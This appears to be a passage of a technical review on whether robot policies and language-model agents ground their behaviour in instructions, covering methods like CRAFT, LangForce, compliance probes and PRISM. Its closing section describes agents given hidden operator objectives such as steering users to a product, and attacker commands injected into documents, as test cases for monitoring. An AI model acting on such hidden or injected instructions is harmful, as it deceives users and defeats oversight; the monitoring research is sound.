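The researchers then tested whether the layers they had found were the ones the policy needs. They trained a version of MolmoBot whose action expert could read from only 3 of the 36 layers, and it succeeded in 46.7% of 3,000 simulated trials, compared with 46.9% for the original. Versions adapted to a single layer succeeded 44.5% of the time with layer 24, which patching had identified, but only 17.8% with layer 12. On a real robot, π0.5 succeeded about as often with layers 14 to 16 alone (67 of 100 trials) as with all 18 layers (64 of 100).

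This band is later than the early layers that Wulff and Cangelosi emphasize, but the results don't necessarily conflict. Wulff and Cangelosi replaced states inside the action expert, whereas the other study replaced the input that the expert receives from the vision-language model.

### A BabyAI agent whose instructions resemble a language model's

Researchers also use similarity scores to compare different models. In *Alignment among Language, Vision and Action Representations*, Milano and Nolfi (2026) trained an agent from scratch to follow instructions, then asked whether it organizes those instructions as language models do. The agent operates in BabyAI, a simulated grid world with coloured balls, boxes and keys. It sees the squares around it and can turn, move forward, and pick up, drop or open things.

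The 108 instructions combine six verb phrases ("go to", "move towards", "pick up", "escape from", "stay away" and "avoid") with three objects and six colours. One part of the network turns the instruction into a vector of 128 numbers, which the agent uses to extract information from the image. The network had no information about the words' meanings before training, so their vectors were shaped only by learning to imitate 10,000 demonstrations. The agent succeeded in up to 95% of "escape" tasks and 85% of the others.

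Milano and Nolfi measured resemblance by neighbour overlap. For each instruction, they listed the k most similar instructions according to the agent and according to another model. The score is the share of the list that the two have in common:

P@k = |list_agent ∩ list_other| / k

They averaged this over all 108 instructions and ten training runs. The table compares the agent with three language models that generate text (DeepSeek, Llama and Qwen), the older language model BERT, and two models of images and text (BLIP and CLIP). The last two rows are calculated values.

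| Compared with the agent | k = 1 | k = 5 | k = 10 | k = 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 0.05 | 0.24 | 0.46 | 0.70 |
| Llama | 0.04 | 0.25 | 0.47 | 0.70 |
| Qwen | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.47 | 0.68 |
| BLIP | 0.07 | 0.25 | 0.47 | 0.66 |
| BERT | 0.02 | 0.18 | 0.27 | 0.35 |
| CLIP | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.23 | 0.31 |
| Random vectors | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.13 |
| Expected by chance, k/107 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.14 |
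| Same verb phrase, otherwise unrelated | 0.06 | 0.29 | 0.59 | 0.88 |

The chance level follows from a formula for unrelated representations that Gröger, Wen and Brbić prove in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026). At k = 15, the agent's overlap with the three text generators is about five times that level. Milano and Nolfi also shuffled the correspondence between instructions 1,000 times, and the real scores were significantly higher than the shuffled ones. The overlap among the text generators was 0.83 to 0.93. Milano and Nolfi conclude that language, vision and action lead to partly shared semantic structures.

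The resemblance is real, but it may reflect wording more than meaning. Each instruction shares its verb phrase with 17 others. If two models both placed these 17 nearest to it but ranked them in unrelated orders, the overlap would average k/17, as in the last row. The agent's scores are about k/17 at k = 1 and lower than k/17 at every larger k, so they give no clear evidence that the resemblance extends to objects or colours.

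The low scores at k = 1 are also evidence against the idea that both models organize instructions by meaning. "Go to the red ball" and "move towards the red ball" require the same behaviour. If both models placed such synonyms closest together, P@1 would be about 0.59, but it never exceeds 0.07.

Shared words are known to make internal states misleadingly similar. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) compared internal states in nine language models and found that a shared word form produced more overlap than a shared meaning. Random vectors and shuffled instructions don't control for this, because both destroy the overlap in wording along with everything else. A better baseline would score the instructions by how many words they share, or use an untrained agent with the same architecture.

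The result also depends on how similarity is measured. Milano and Nolfi rotated the agent's vectors to fit each model's as closely as possible, then measured the remaining mismatch, which is typically about 1.0 for unrelated vectors. It was still 0.75 to 0.80 for the three text generators and above 0.85 for BLIP, even though BLIP's neighbour overlap with the agent was nearly as high as theirs.

Even a perfect score would show only that two models arrange the same sentences in the same way. Llama has never acted in this grid world, so its resemblance to the agent cannot show that Llama's vectors guide behaviour there. The evidence of the agent's grounding comes from its success rate. BabyAI varies the objects and their positions between episodes and picks at random among the instructions possible in the scene, so the agent could hardly do so well without using what it was told. Milano and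 Nolfi acknowledge that their measures do not test causal grounding. To test whether the resemblance matters for behaviour, they could fit a rotation from Llama's vectors to the agent's on some of the instructions, give the agent the rotated Llama vector for a held-out instruction, and see whether it goes to the right object.

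## Training robots on instructions that the scene does not suggest (CRAFT, 2026)

If a policy ignores instructions because each scene came with only one task in training, the most direct fix is to train it on other instructions in the same scene, but no recording shows the right movements for those instructions. *Same Scene, Different Task* (Yang, Na and colleagues, 2026) introduces CRAFT, a training method that reuses movements from recordings of other tasks. CRAFT raised π0.5's success on new combinations of familiar steps from 8.4% to 84.2%. Partial versions of the method show that a contrastive loss can sort a policy's internal states by task while the policy still fails on new instructions almost every time.

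### Four colour pairs in training, twelve in the test

The main benchmark, Pick-Place, is a simulated table with a cube and a plate in each of four colours. Each instruction names one cube and one plate, which gives 16 combinations. The training data contain 50 demonstrations for each of the four same-colour pairs, such as the blue cube on the blue plate. The test uses the other 12 pairs, so the robot has practised every pick and every placement, but not in these combinations. TRA's tests chained familiar steps into new sequences, whereas Pick-Place keeps the sequence the same and changes only the colours. A second benchmark, Pick-Place-Press, adds a button to press and uses two colours. Training covers two of its eight combinations, all-red and all-blue.

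The first frame leaves two bits of uncertainty about which of the four training tasks to do, so a policy needs the instruction to choose a cube. Once the gripper holds the blue cube, every demonstration continues to the blue plate, so the name of the plate adds no information. The two colour words always agree in training, so a policy can fit the data perfectly by using only one of them. Given an instruction that mixes colours, such a policy would carry out a same-colour task and score 0%. Choosing a cube and a plate at random would succeed one time in 16, or 6%.

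With standard fine-tuning of the whole network, π0.5, π0 and GR00T N1.7 completed 99% to 100% of the demonstrated pairs, but only 8.4%, 2.8% and 1.1% of the new ones.

A preliminary experiment by Yang and colleagues suggests that the visual shortcut to which they attribute such failures is only part of the explanation. They gave publicly released policies five new combinations of object and destination in LIBERO's Goal scene. π0.5 completed 50.9% of these trials. In another 38.4% it did a familiar task with the right object, such as putting the wine bottle on the rack instead of the stove. π0 completed only 2.9%, and in 48.8% it did a familiar task with the right destination but the wrong object. All of these tasks start from the same scene, so π0 must have used the destination in the instruction to select a task, while neglecting the object.

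### Separating the skill from the scene

CRAFT treats a task as a series of skills, each consisting of an operation and its object, such as "pick the blue cube" or "place on the green plate". It adds two groups of tokens, 64 in total, between the action expert and the image and text tokens that the expert would normally use. The skill tokens use the images and the instruction to produce a skill representation, z_skill. The state tokens use only the images to produce a state representation, z_state. The action expert receives only z_skill and z_state, so the instruction is meant to affect the robot's actions only through z_skill. The skill tokens also need the images because the instruction alone does not indicate whether the robot is still picking or already placing.

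Training also requires a skill label for every frame. A vision-language model supplies these labels by finding the frame in which the grasped cube starts to move with the gripper. The robot does not need the labels at run time.

The total loss has four parts:

L = L_fm + β · L_skill + γ · (L_preserve + L_change)

L_fm is the usual flow-matching loss on the demonstrations. L_skill is a contrastive loss, but it does not compare vectors by their inner product, as LACMA's does. It scores a skill representation by how well the action expert predicts a movement with it. For the movement in frame i and the skill representation from frame j, the score is:

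s(i ← j) = −‖v(z_state from i, z_skill from j) − uᵢ‖² / σᵢ

Here v is the direction the action expert predicts, uᵢ is the direction that leads to the demonstrated movement, and σᵢ adjusts for the size of the movement. The loss falls when the score is high for j from another recording of the same skill and low for j from a recording of the same operation on a different object.

The last two parts, L_preserve and L_change, use counterfactual instructions. CRAFT creates these by keeping a training frame and changing its instruction to a combination that has no demonstration. L_preserve applies when the change affects only a later step, and L_change applies when it affects the current step.

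### One frame through all the losses

Suppose the robot has been given the instruction "pick the blue cube and place it on the blue plate" and is reaching for the blue cube. To keep the arithmetic simple, let the movement be a single number, positive to the right and negative to the left, and leave out the noise and the scaling by σ. The demonstrated movement is 0.4. The predictions in the table are made up.

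| Loss | Where z_skill comes from | Where z_state and the target come from | Prediction | Target | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L_fm | This frame, original instruction | This frame | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.01 |
| L_skill, match | Another recording of picking the blue cube | This frame | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.04 |
| L_skill, negative | Picking the red cube | This frame | −0.1 | 0.4 | 0.25 |
| L_skill, negative | Picking the green cube | This frame | −0.4 | 0.4 | 0.64 |
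| L_skill, negative | Picking the yellow cube | This frame | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.16 |
| L_preserve | This frame, "blue cube, green plate" | This frame | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.09 |
| L_change | This frame, "green cube, blue plate" | A recording of picking the green cube | 0.1 | −0.5 | 0.36 |

For L_skill, CRAFT divides the scores by a temperature of 0.1 and exponentiates them, which gives 0.670 for the match and 0.082, 0.002 and 0.202 for the negatives. The match's share of the total is 0.670 / 0.956, or 70%, so the loss is −log 0.70 = 0.36. With the paper's weights, β = 0.03 and γ = 1, the total loss is 0.01 + 0.01 + 0.09 + 0.36 = 0.47.

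For L_preserve, the frame's own movement is still the right target, because the robot should keep reaching for the blue cube until it has it, even if the plate is different.

L_change is harder because the robot should now turn to the green cube, and no recording shows how to do that from this position. The movement can't be copied from a green-cube recording, where the arm and cubes are in different places, so CRAFT inserts this frame's z_skill into that recording, where the right movement is known to be −0.5. The prediction of 0.1 is wrong because z_skill still partly stands for the blue cube. The two counterfactual losses leave the action expert's weights and z_state unchanged, so training can reduce the error only by changing z_skill until it works as "pick the green cube".

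CRAFT uses the same procedure after the grasp. When the gripper holds the blue cube and the new instruction names the green plate, CRAFT inserts z_skill into a recording of the robot moving the green cube to the green plate. A representation that encodes only the colour of the cube in the gripper would fail here.

### Results on new combinations

The table gives percentage success rates on new combinations. LoRA adjusts the vision-language model only through small added matrices, and "frozen" leaves it unchanged. "One skill at a time" trains the policy on separate steps, then gives it the steps in sequence at run time.

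| Training | Pick-Place: π0.5 | π0 | GR00T N1.7 | Pick-Place-Press: π0.5 | π0 | GR00T N1.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 8.4 | 2.8 | 1.1 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 1.1 |
| LoRA | 46.3 | 1.0 | 2.6 | 15.4 | 0.7 | 1.0 |
| Frozen vision-language model | 21.1 | 3.0 | 2.2 | 0.9 | 1.5 | 1.1 |
| One skill at a time | 25.7 | 12.7 | 13.1 | 5.8 | 0.3 | 2.0 |
| CRAFT | 84.2 | 64.3 | 72.1 | 62.6 | 40.7 | 31.9 |

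CRAFT leads in every comparison, and it still completed 94% to 99.7% of the demonstrated combinations. For π0.5, the fairest comparison is with LoRA, which reduces CRAFT's lead on Pick-Place from 76 points to 38. LoRA did not help π0 or GR00T N1.7, although all three models learned from the same demonstrations. *When Listening Becomes Easier* (2026) argues that research has mostly blamed visual shortcuts on a lack of varied data and has not studied why some architectures are more prone to them than others.

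Splitting the task into single steps helped surprisingly little. The current instruction may cover only the placement, but the blue cube went to the blue plate in every training demonstration, so the policy can still select the plate based on the cube in the gripper instead of the text.

GR00T N1.7's 31.9% on Pick-Place-Press comes mainly from two of the six new combinations: a red cube with a blue plate and blue button, and a blue cube with a red plate and red button. In both, the plate and the button have the same colour, as they always did in the demonstrations. A policy that always succeeded on these two and never on the other four would score 33.3%. The model seems to have learned to choose the cube's colour independently of the plate's, but hardly to choose the plate's independently of the button's.

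The percentages are probably a little too high for all methods, because Yang and colleagues saved six versions of each policy during training, picked the one with the highest success on the new combinations, and reported its score from the same trials. They also trained each policy only once. Neither problem could plausibly explain gaps of 40 points or more.

An experiment on a real robot arm used 20 demonstrations for each same-colour pair. With new pairs, π0.5 completed 9 of 60 trials after full fine-tuning and 43 of 60 with CRAFT. Each version completed 19 of 20 trials with the demonstrated pairs. In one example, both versions picked up the blue cube as instructed, but the fully fine-tuned version put it on the blue plate instead of the green one.

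Yang and colleagues also intervened on z_skill by replacing it with the representation from another recording, leaving the view and the noise unchanged. When the other recording showed the same skill, π0.5's predicted movement changed by an average of 4%. When it showed the same operation on a different object, the change was much larger. This is evidence that the policy causally uses z_skill, though the test measures only the size of the change. A second test examined the direction by changing the named cube or plate while keeping the view fixed. CRAFT's predicted paths then went toward different targets, while those of the standard policy mostly overlapped.

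### Neatly sorted states that do not help

The most instructive experiment removes some of the losses while keeping the extra tokens. The table gives success on Pick-Place, in percent.

| Losses added to L_fm | π0.5, demonstrated | π0.5, new | GR00T N1.7, demonstrated | GR00T N1.7, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.8 | 1.9 | 99.3 | 3.8 |
| L_skill | 99.2 | 0.3 | 97.2 | 6.1 |
| L_skill and L_preserve | 99.8 | 0.4 | 97.3 | 5.3 |
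| L_skill and L_change | 97.7 | 14.7 | 94.5 | 12.1 |
| All three | 99.0 | 84.2 | 99.0 | 72.1 |

Two-dimensional maps of z_skill, the usual visual check, show that the contrastive loss separates the colours into distinct clusters within picking and within placing, whereas they are more mixed without it. But on new combinations, the contrastive loss alone leaves π0.5 at 0.3% and GR00T N1.7 at 6.1%.

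This is probably because the model can minimise the loss without distinguishing the instruction from the view. In every demonstration where the robot should place something on the blue plate, the gripper holds the blue cube. If z_skill encodes the colour of that cube, the clusters are perfect and L_skill is low, but the policy will take the blue cube to the blue plate whatever the instruction. The maps cannot reveal this, because they include only demonstrations, in which the colours match, and so do not show where the state for "blue cube, green plate" would fall. LACMA's contrastive loss, which did not clearly improve success by itself, was also used without counterfactual instructions.

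L_preserve adds nothing by itself because a policy can satisfy it by ignoring the text and continuing what it was doing. L_change requires the policy to use the text, but by itself it raises success only to between 12% and 15%, possibly because it allows a different shortcut. When the robot is reaching for the blue cube, L_change only trains it to switch to another cube. The policy could therefore learn to switch whenever the instruction mixes colours, and would then abandon the blue cube even when the instruction is "blue cube, green plate". L_preserve supplies the missing cases, where the robot should keep reaching for the same cube. This would explain why the two losses work much better together.

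Yang and colleagues do not report a version with both counterfactual losses but without the contrastive loss, L_skill, so it is unclear how much L_skill contributes to the 84.2%. Their additional experiments vary only the number of extra tokens and their split between skill and state. L_skill may be necessary, because L_change inserts skill representations into other recordings and L_skill trains those representations to be interchangeable. But the experiment does show that L_skill is not sufficient.

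### What CRAFT assumes

CRAFT requires a fixed order of operations and at least one demonstration of every skill that a new combination uses, so it would not help a robot that has to press the button first or pick up a cube of a fifth colour. Yang and colleagues also assume that later steps do not affect the current movement. That is true of cubes, but a person grasps a mug differently to put it on a shelf than to hang it on a hook. L_preserve would train the robot to use the same grasp for both.

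The test is also easier for CRAFT than for the methods it outperforms. CRAFT's counterfactual instructions come from the 12 cube and plate pairs without demonstrations, and the test uses the same 12 pairs. CRAFT has therefore trained on the test instructions, while the standard policies have never received an instruction with two different colours. Leaving a few pairs out of the counterfactual instructions and testing CRAFT on those would show whether it has learned to combine any cube with any plate.

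### Amplifying the effect of the instruction

Other remedies leave the demonstrations as they are and try to give the instruction more weight. The one from *When Vision Overrides Language*, counterfactual action guidance, exaggerates the instruction's effect on the action at run time:

a = a_without + ω · (a_with − a_without)

Suppose the usual target is on the right and the instructed one is on the left. If the action is 0.4 without the instruction and 0.1 with it, a guidance strength ω of 1.5 gives 0.4 + 1.5 × (0.1 − 0.4) = −0.05, and the arm starts to move left. The simplest version uses the same policy for both actions and leaves the text empty to compute the action without the instruction. It raised π0.5's success on LIBERO-CF from 13.2% to 16.8%. Using a separately trained vision-only policy for the action without the instruction raised it to 21.7%. Either version takes about 1.6 times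 as long to compute an action.

Guidance can only amplify a difference that already points in the right direction. In Yang and colleagues' tests on Pick-Place, it raised the LoRA version of π0.5 from 46.3% to 66.5%, but π0 and GR00T N1.7 stayed below 7%. *Correcting WHERE, Preserving HOW* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested guidance on 16 LIBERO tasks that each change one element of a familiar task, such as the object or the destination. It raised π0.5's success rate on these tasks only from 39.0% to 41.4% and lowered it on the original tasks from 94.0% to 81.4%.

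Their own method, ReGuide, achieved 94.5% on the same 16 tasks without retraining π0.5. When the arm heads for the wrong object, ReGuide moves the gripper near the right one and lets the policy continue from there. The 94.5% figure relies on exact object positions from the simulator, and success was 87.5% with positions estimated from camera images. Success still depended heavily on the policy's actions after the handover, falling to 38.1% when a fixed "descend and close the gripper" routine replaced them. π0.5 could therefore handle the objects in most of these tasks, and failed mainly because it went to the wrong place. But a separate module matches the words to the objects, so ReGuide makes the behaviour follow the instruction without making the policy's own states better grounded.

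Lian and colleagues address the problem in training. The aim of their method, LangForce, is to reward actions that reveal the instruction, as measured by the following ratio:

log [π(a | v, ℓ) / p(a | v)] = log p(ℓ | a, v) − log p(ℓ | v)

If the demonstrated action has a probability of 0.9 with the instruction and 0.3 without it, the log ratio is log 3, or about 1.10. If the probability is 0.9 in both cases, the log ratio is 0 because the instruction made no difference. CRAFT uses a loss that is only loosely related to this log ratio. The loss trains the model to predict the instruction from the image and a set of extra tokens, but those tokens are computed from the image alone, so they cannot contain anything about the instruction that the image lacks.

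LangForce nevertheless raised success in SimplerEnv from 55.2% to 66.5%. Without the term for the ratio, success was 61.3%, so over half of the gain came from the rest of the design. Simply training the model to predict the instruction from the image gave 56.9%. On the RoboCasa benchmark, LangForce raised success from 47.8% to 52.6%, but a policy trained without any instructions already scored 44.7%, so this benchmark is a weak test of language use. A test on a real robot is more informative, because the training data included four different vegetables in the same scene. LangForce picked and placed the right one in 97 of 120 trials, compared with 71 for the standard policy. With a red block, whose colour was absent from the robot's training demonstrations, LangForce succeeded in 9 of 30 trials and the standard policy in 2.

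### Adding instructions and movements to the data

CRAFT borrows its movements from existing recordings. Glossop, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *CAST*, generate new ones. At points where a recorded robot could have done something else, a vision-language model proposes other instructions that fit the view, each with a simple command such as "turn left". A second policy, trained only on simple commands, then produces the movement. Each view thus comes with several instructions that call for different actions. With c for the simple command, the information that the instruction adds about the action has a lower bound:

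I(a; ℓ | v) ≥ H(c | v) − H(c | ℓ, v)

If four commands are equally likely at some point and each instruction determines one of them, the bound is 2 bits. The bound assumes correct labels, but human judges found only about 70% of the new instructions and movements accurate.

Even so, the robots followed instructions better. In the per-task results, a wheeled robot trained with CAST completed 68 of 135 navigation trials, compared with 23 for one trained without the added instructions. With distracting objects on the table, a robot arm trained with CAST completed 32 of 60 trials, compared with 19 without it. (The paper gives a total of 35 instead of 32, but its per-task results add up to 32.) Without the distractors, the scores were 35 with CAST and 32 without it, as expected if the benefit lies in choosing the right object. The gains were uneven across tasks. Success at putting a mushroom in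 a pot rose from 0 to 8 out of 10, but success at putting it on a plate fell from 8 to 4.

*When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories* takes the opposite approach to CAST. It keeps the instruction fixed and changes the scene, so that the same instruction requires a different movement. This targets policies that respond to an instruction by repeating a memorized path.

A policy's own internal states can also be a source of new demonstrations. Peng, Lu and Peng (2026), in *Unleashing More Actions via Action Compositional Training for VLA Models*, average the states at the instruction's tokens over many runs of a task, which gives a vector T₁ for one task and T₂ for another. While the robot moves, they edit the current states h as follows:

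h ← h + (1 − 2α)(T₁ − T₂)

As α rises from 0 to 1, the edit changes from T₁ − T₂ to T₂ − T₁, so the robot begins with the first task and ends with the second. For example, it might pick up the first task's object and take it to the second task's destination. Peng and colleagues keep the runs that pass the simulator's success check, about 30 to 40 per new task, and train an ordinary policy on them. Success rates on two sets of recombined LIBERO tasks rose by 52.7 and 49.0 percentage points. The policy was tested on the same tasks it was trained on, so these gains are not evidence that it can handle other combinations. But the successful runs show that editing the instruction states can produce behaviour that no person demonstrated.

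A few real demonstrations can also help. In *When Vision Overrides Language*, π0.5 learned from 20 demonstrations of one usual task per scene and was tested on four other instructions, with ten trials each. It succeeded in 3 of 40 trials with no demonstrations of the new tasks, in 8 with one demonstration of each, and in 22 with two. Counterfactual action guidance raised these numbers to 8, 20 and 30.

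## Agents built on language models

A robot can neglect its instruction because the scene suggests a task. An agent built on a language model usually works from text alone. It receives a request and material such as files or web pages, and it acts by writing text, such as a command or a message.

The hidden states of an agent built on a language model contain its instruction. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) prove that in standard language models, two different prompts almost surely give different states at the last token. They also recover prompts from states, using an algorithm that works one token at a time. The state at each position depends only on the text up to that position, so once the algorithm has recovered the first few tokens, it can try candidates for the next one until the resulting state matches. Given the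 states at every position of one layer of GPT-2 Small, an older model, it recovered all 100 test prompts exactly.

Some method can therefore always decode the instruction, although a simple probe may fail. Decoding the instruction doesn't show what the agent will do. An agent's input often contains several instructions, such as the operator's rules, the user's request and perhaps a command an attacker has hidden in a web page. The states preserve all of them, including any the agent refuses to carry out. A test like LACMA's, in which a probe picks the right instruction from a list, therefore can't show which instruction the agent is following.

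### A direction that predicts compliance

Heo, Heinze-Deml and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs “know” internally when they follow instructions?*, asked whether hidden states reveal in advance if a model will comply. They combined simple tasks with instructions that a program can check, such as including a certain keyword, and recorded whether each response complied. A linear probe then learned to predict the outcome from a hidden state h:

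p(complies) = σ(D · h + b)

The function σ turns any number into a probability. The weights D define a direction, and the probe assigns a higher probability of compliance to states that lie further along it. Heo and colleagues call this direction the instruction-following dimension.

The probe's score is its AUROC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure. The score was between 0.74 and 0.88 on tasks absent from the probe's training data, but on new types of instruction it was close to 0.5, the score expected from random guessing.

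This pattern may arise because the probe recognizes the type of instruction. The models' success rates differed greatly between types, so recognizing the type could be enough to do well on new tasks. Suppose a model follows 90% of instructions to include a keyword and 30% of instructions to avoid one, and the data contain equally many of each. A probe that always gives the first type the higher score has an AUROC of 0.81, counting ties as half. That is in the middle of the reported range, although the probe can't tell which of two prompts of the same type the model will follow. Such a probe would have no basis for predicting success on a new type of instruction.

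Heo and colleagues also moved the states along the direction while the model was responding:

h ← h + αD

Adding the vector D to the models' states made the models comply more often than moving the states in random directions did, without making the answers worse, so the direction influences behaviour. But D is the same whatever the instruction asks for, so it can't specify which keyword to include. It may make compliance more likely in general, but it does not encode the instruction, as a state must to be grounded in language.

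The direction seems to represent something fairly shallow. Heo and colleagues found that it is more closely related to how a prompt is phrased than to how difficult the task or instruction is. A high value may mean only that the prompt is phrased in a way the model handles well.

Later work also makes a universal signal of compliance less likely. Rocchetti and Ferrara (2026), in *How LLMs Follow Instructions*, trained probes on nine kinds of instruction, from word counts to the tone of a review, in three models. Probes trained on all nine kinds had an average accuracy of 63% to 72%, depending on the model, compared with 71% to 76% for probes trained on one kind. The difference is modest, but removing the information that the general probe used also had little effect on most of the specialized probes. Rocchetti and Ferrara conclude that models combine many separate skills to follow instructions.

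They also report that their probes were about 50% accurate before the response began and 85% to 95% accurate during it. They infer that models monitor compliance as they write and do not plan it beforehand, which seems to contradict Heo and colleagues' success in predicting compliance in advance. However, some responses came from existing datasets, not from the model under study. When a prompt is paired with one good and one bad response from a dataset, the model's states before the response are identical in both cases, so no probe could tell them apart. Once the response has begun, a probe can rely partly on the text itself. The experiment is therefore a poor test of whether a model's states predict its own compliance.

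### An agent's map of a maze

Many agents have to choose a series of actions to reach a goal, so their states need to relate the goal to the current situation. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied this with the language model GPT-OSS-20B. The model received a grid drawn in text, with one token per square, and had to reach a goal square one move at a time.

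About 87% of the agent's moves were optimal, meaning they lay on a shortest path. The share fell from 97% in 7 by 7 grids to 79% in 15 by 15 grids. Rotating or reflecting the grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference, so the agent did not seem to depend on a familiar layout.

The agent was less robust to a distracting object. When it needed a key to open a door on the way to the goal, it succeeded every time. When Arghal and colleagues removed the door, the agent reached the goal in 98.9% of runs but picked up the useless key in 17%, and 75% of its wrong moves went toward the key. They suspect that the model associates keys with progress in games, and that this association competes with the goal in the prompt. The robots' habit of reaching for a familiar object is similar but much stronger.

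The researchers then tried to decode the agent's representation of the grid. They took hidden states from the last three tokens of the prompt, which belong to its fixed formatting. Given these states and the coordinates of a square, a probe (a small network) predicted whether the square held the agent, the goal, a wall or nothing. The grid is in the prompt, so the model's hidden states must contain it somewhere. The probe tested whether the model had gathered this information at these three tokens in a form that a small network could read.

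The model's internal states encoded a rough map of the grid. A probe with one hidden layer classified about 70% of squares correctly, and up to 75.7% at one grid size, where a linear probe got only 39.1%. The probe found most agent and goal squares but also gave their neighbours the same labels. Its best guess for either position was off by less than two squares on average. After the model had reasoned about its move in text, accuracy fell from 75% to 60%, possibly because the states then encoded less about the grid and more about the choice of action.

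### Do the agent's mistakes fit its map?

An agent that makes a wrong move may be acting sensibly on a wrong map. For example, if the map places the goal one column too far left, going left may be the best move on that map. Arghal and colleagues therefore calculated the best moves on each decoded map and compared them with the agent's actual moves. The table gives the results as percentages.

| Wall density (1 = full maze) | Moves optimal on the real grid | Moves optimal on the decoded map | Wrong moves that were optimal on the decoded map |
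|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 100.0 | 94.6 | no wrong moves |
| 0.2 | 94.5 | 89.1 | 88.4 |
| 0.4 | 88.9 | 90.0 | 82.4 |
| 0.6 | 87.3 | 80.3 | 49.6 |
| 0.8 | 84.4 | 75.4 | 47.8 |
| 1.0 | 66.6 | 65.8 | 37.4 |

Averaged over grid sizes, 82.5% of the agent's moves were optimal on the decoded map. Among the moves that were wrong on the real grid, 57.9% were optimal on the decoded map. Arghal and colleagues take this as evidence that many of the agent's failures come from an inaccurate picture of the grid rather than a lack of goal-directedness.

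Chance accounts for some of the 57.9%. In an open grid, two of the four possible moves often lead closer to the goal, so a random map would make up to half of the wrong moves look right. In a full maze, only one move does, so a random map would make about a quarter of them look right. The observed shares, 88.4% at a density of 0.2 and 37.4% in full mazes, are above these rough baselines, but the result in mazes is weaker than the average suggests.

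The real grid also explains the agent's moves slightly better than the decoded map does, so some of the map's errors probably come from the probe rather than the agent. When the researchers allowed several candidate positions for the agent and the goal, the decoded maps fitted more moves than the real grid. But adding candidates can only increase the number of moves that count as optimal, so this is weak evidence that the agent plans with an uncertain map.

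A second probe predicted the agent's next ten moves all at once. It got the first move right 41.5% of the time before the model reasoned and 66.5% afterwards. Before reasoning, it got all of the first five moves right 7.3% of the time, compared with 0.1% for random guessing. This may not be evidence of a plan, because paths often run straight. A probe that predicted only the first move and repeated it four times would also score about 7% if the agent kept its direction in 65% of steps.

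Activation patching gave little support to the idea that the agent uses the decoded map. Replacing the states at a single layer of the formatting tokens had no effect on the agent's moves. Patching changed the moves only when it covered all layers, and only at the grid tokens or the token just before the action. The agent may reread the grid in its prompt whenever it needs to, in which case the map at the formatting tokens would be a by-product.

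*LLMs Know the Constraint But Do Not Use It* (2026) reports a similar result for GPT-OSS-20B. The researchers gave models problems with a constraint that the prompt implied but did not state. Using probes, they could predict whether the constraint applied with 88.0% accuracy in GPT-OSS-20B and 94.5% in Qwen3-14B. They then copied in a state from a run in which the prompt stated the constraint. In Qwen3-14B, this shifted the decision toward the right answer by 6.4 nats, which multiplies the odds by about 600. In GPT-OSS-20B, it had almost no effect. The researchers conclude that GPT-OSS-20B encodes the constraint without using it in its decision. Arghal and colleagues' results suggest that patching one layer of this model may instead be too weak an intervention.

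### Recovering the whole set of instructions

A probe tests for one thing that a researcher chose in advance. For monitoring an agent, a list of every instruction in its states, including ones nobody thought to look for, would be more useful. In *PRISM*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2026) trained a system to write such lists.

PRISM takes the layer-16 states of the last 128 tokens in a response written by the target model, Qwen3.5-9B. A learned linear layer converts each state into a vector that the model can take as input in place of a word. The same model, with small trainable matrices added to its frozen weights, then receives these 128 vectors and writes a bulleted list of instructions.

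Training has two stages. PRISM first learns to reproduce the correct lists for about 280,000 prompts. This stage penalizes a correct instruction in different words, so the second stage uses another language model as a judge. PRISM writes six lists for the same states, the judge scores them, and training makes the lists that beat the group's average more likely. The score is:

r = coverage − 0.4 · hallucination − length penalty

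Coverage is the share of true instructions that appear in the list. The hallucination rate is the share of listed items that have no support. The length penalty applies only when the number of listed items is less than 50% or more than 150% of the number of true instructions.

One example in the paper is a request with four instructions: write an email to the user's boss, make it polite, mention the date of a meeting and do not reveal a surprise party. If PRISM listed the email, the politeness and an invented word limit, coverage would be 2/4 and the hallucination rate 1/3, giving a score of 0.5 − 0.13 = 0.37.

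The test used 1,000 prompts of four kinds: ordinary requests, requests that set constraints on role or style, prompts in which the operator had given the assistant a hidden objective, such as steering users toward a product, and prompts in which an attacker had injected a command into a document. The last two kinds did not appear in training. The table shows coverage in percent. LatentQA and Activation Oracles are earlier methods that train a model to answer questions about hidden states. GPT-5.5 received only the text of the response.

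| Method | Ordinary requests | Constraints | Hidden objectives | Injected commands | Average | Only the hidden or injected instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, text only | 91.9 | 44.4 | 46.1 | 53.6 | 59.0 | 54.6 |
| LatentQA | 76.7 | 31.1 | 36.6 | 32.5 | 44.2 | 35.6 |
| Activation Oracles | 89.8 | 39.8 | 41.7 | 42.9 | 53.6 | 44.8 |
| PRISM, first stage only | 97.1 | 66.1 | 59.9 | 53.1 | 69.1 | 67.2 |
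| PRISM | 97.7 | 76.1 | 64.6 | 68.5 | 76.7 | 76.0 |

PRISM has the highest coverage throughout, and its hallucination rate averages 2%. Its coverage was also 77.2% on 24,953 examples from three public collections of injected commands. It scored lowest, at 66.7%, on the collection that focuses on agents with tools.

Surprisingly, GPT-5.5 covered more than either of the earlier methods, although they had access to hidden states and it did not. Much of the instruction is evident from the response. PRISM's 18-point lead over GPT-5.5 may partly reflect its training on this task, which GPT-5.5 did not receive. A better baseline would train the same 9-billion-parameter model to write lists from the response text.

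Gressel and colleagues tested where PRISM gets its information. They kept the response fixed but blocked the response tokens from drawing on the prompt while they recorded the states. Average coverage fell from 76.7% to 53.8%. For ordinary requests it fell only to 93.0%, but for hidden objectives it fell by about half, from 64.6% to 32.8%. The states therefore seem to add the most information when the instruction is hard to infer from the response. However, PRISM was not trained on states recorded with the prompt blocked, which may account for some of the drop.

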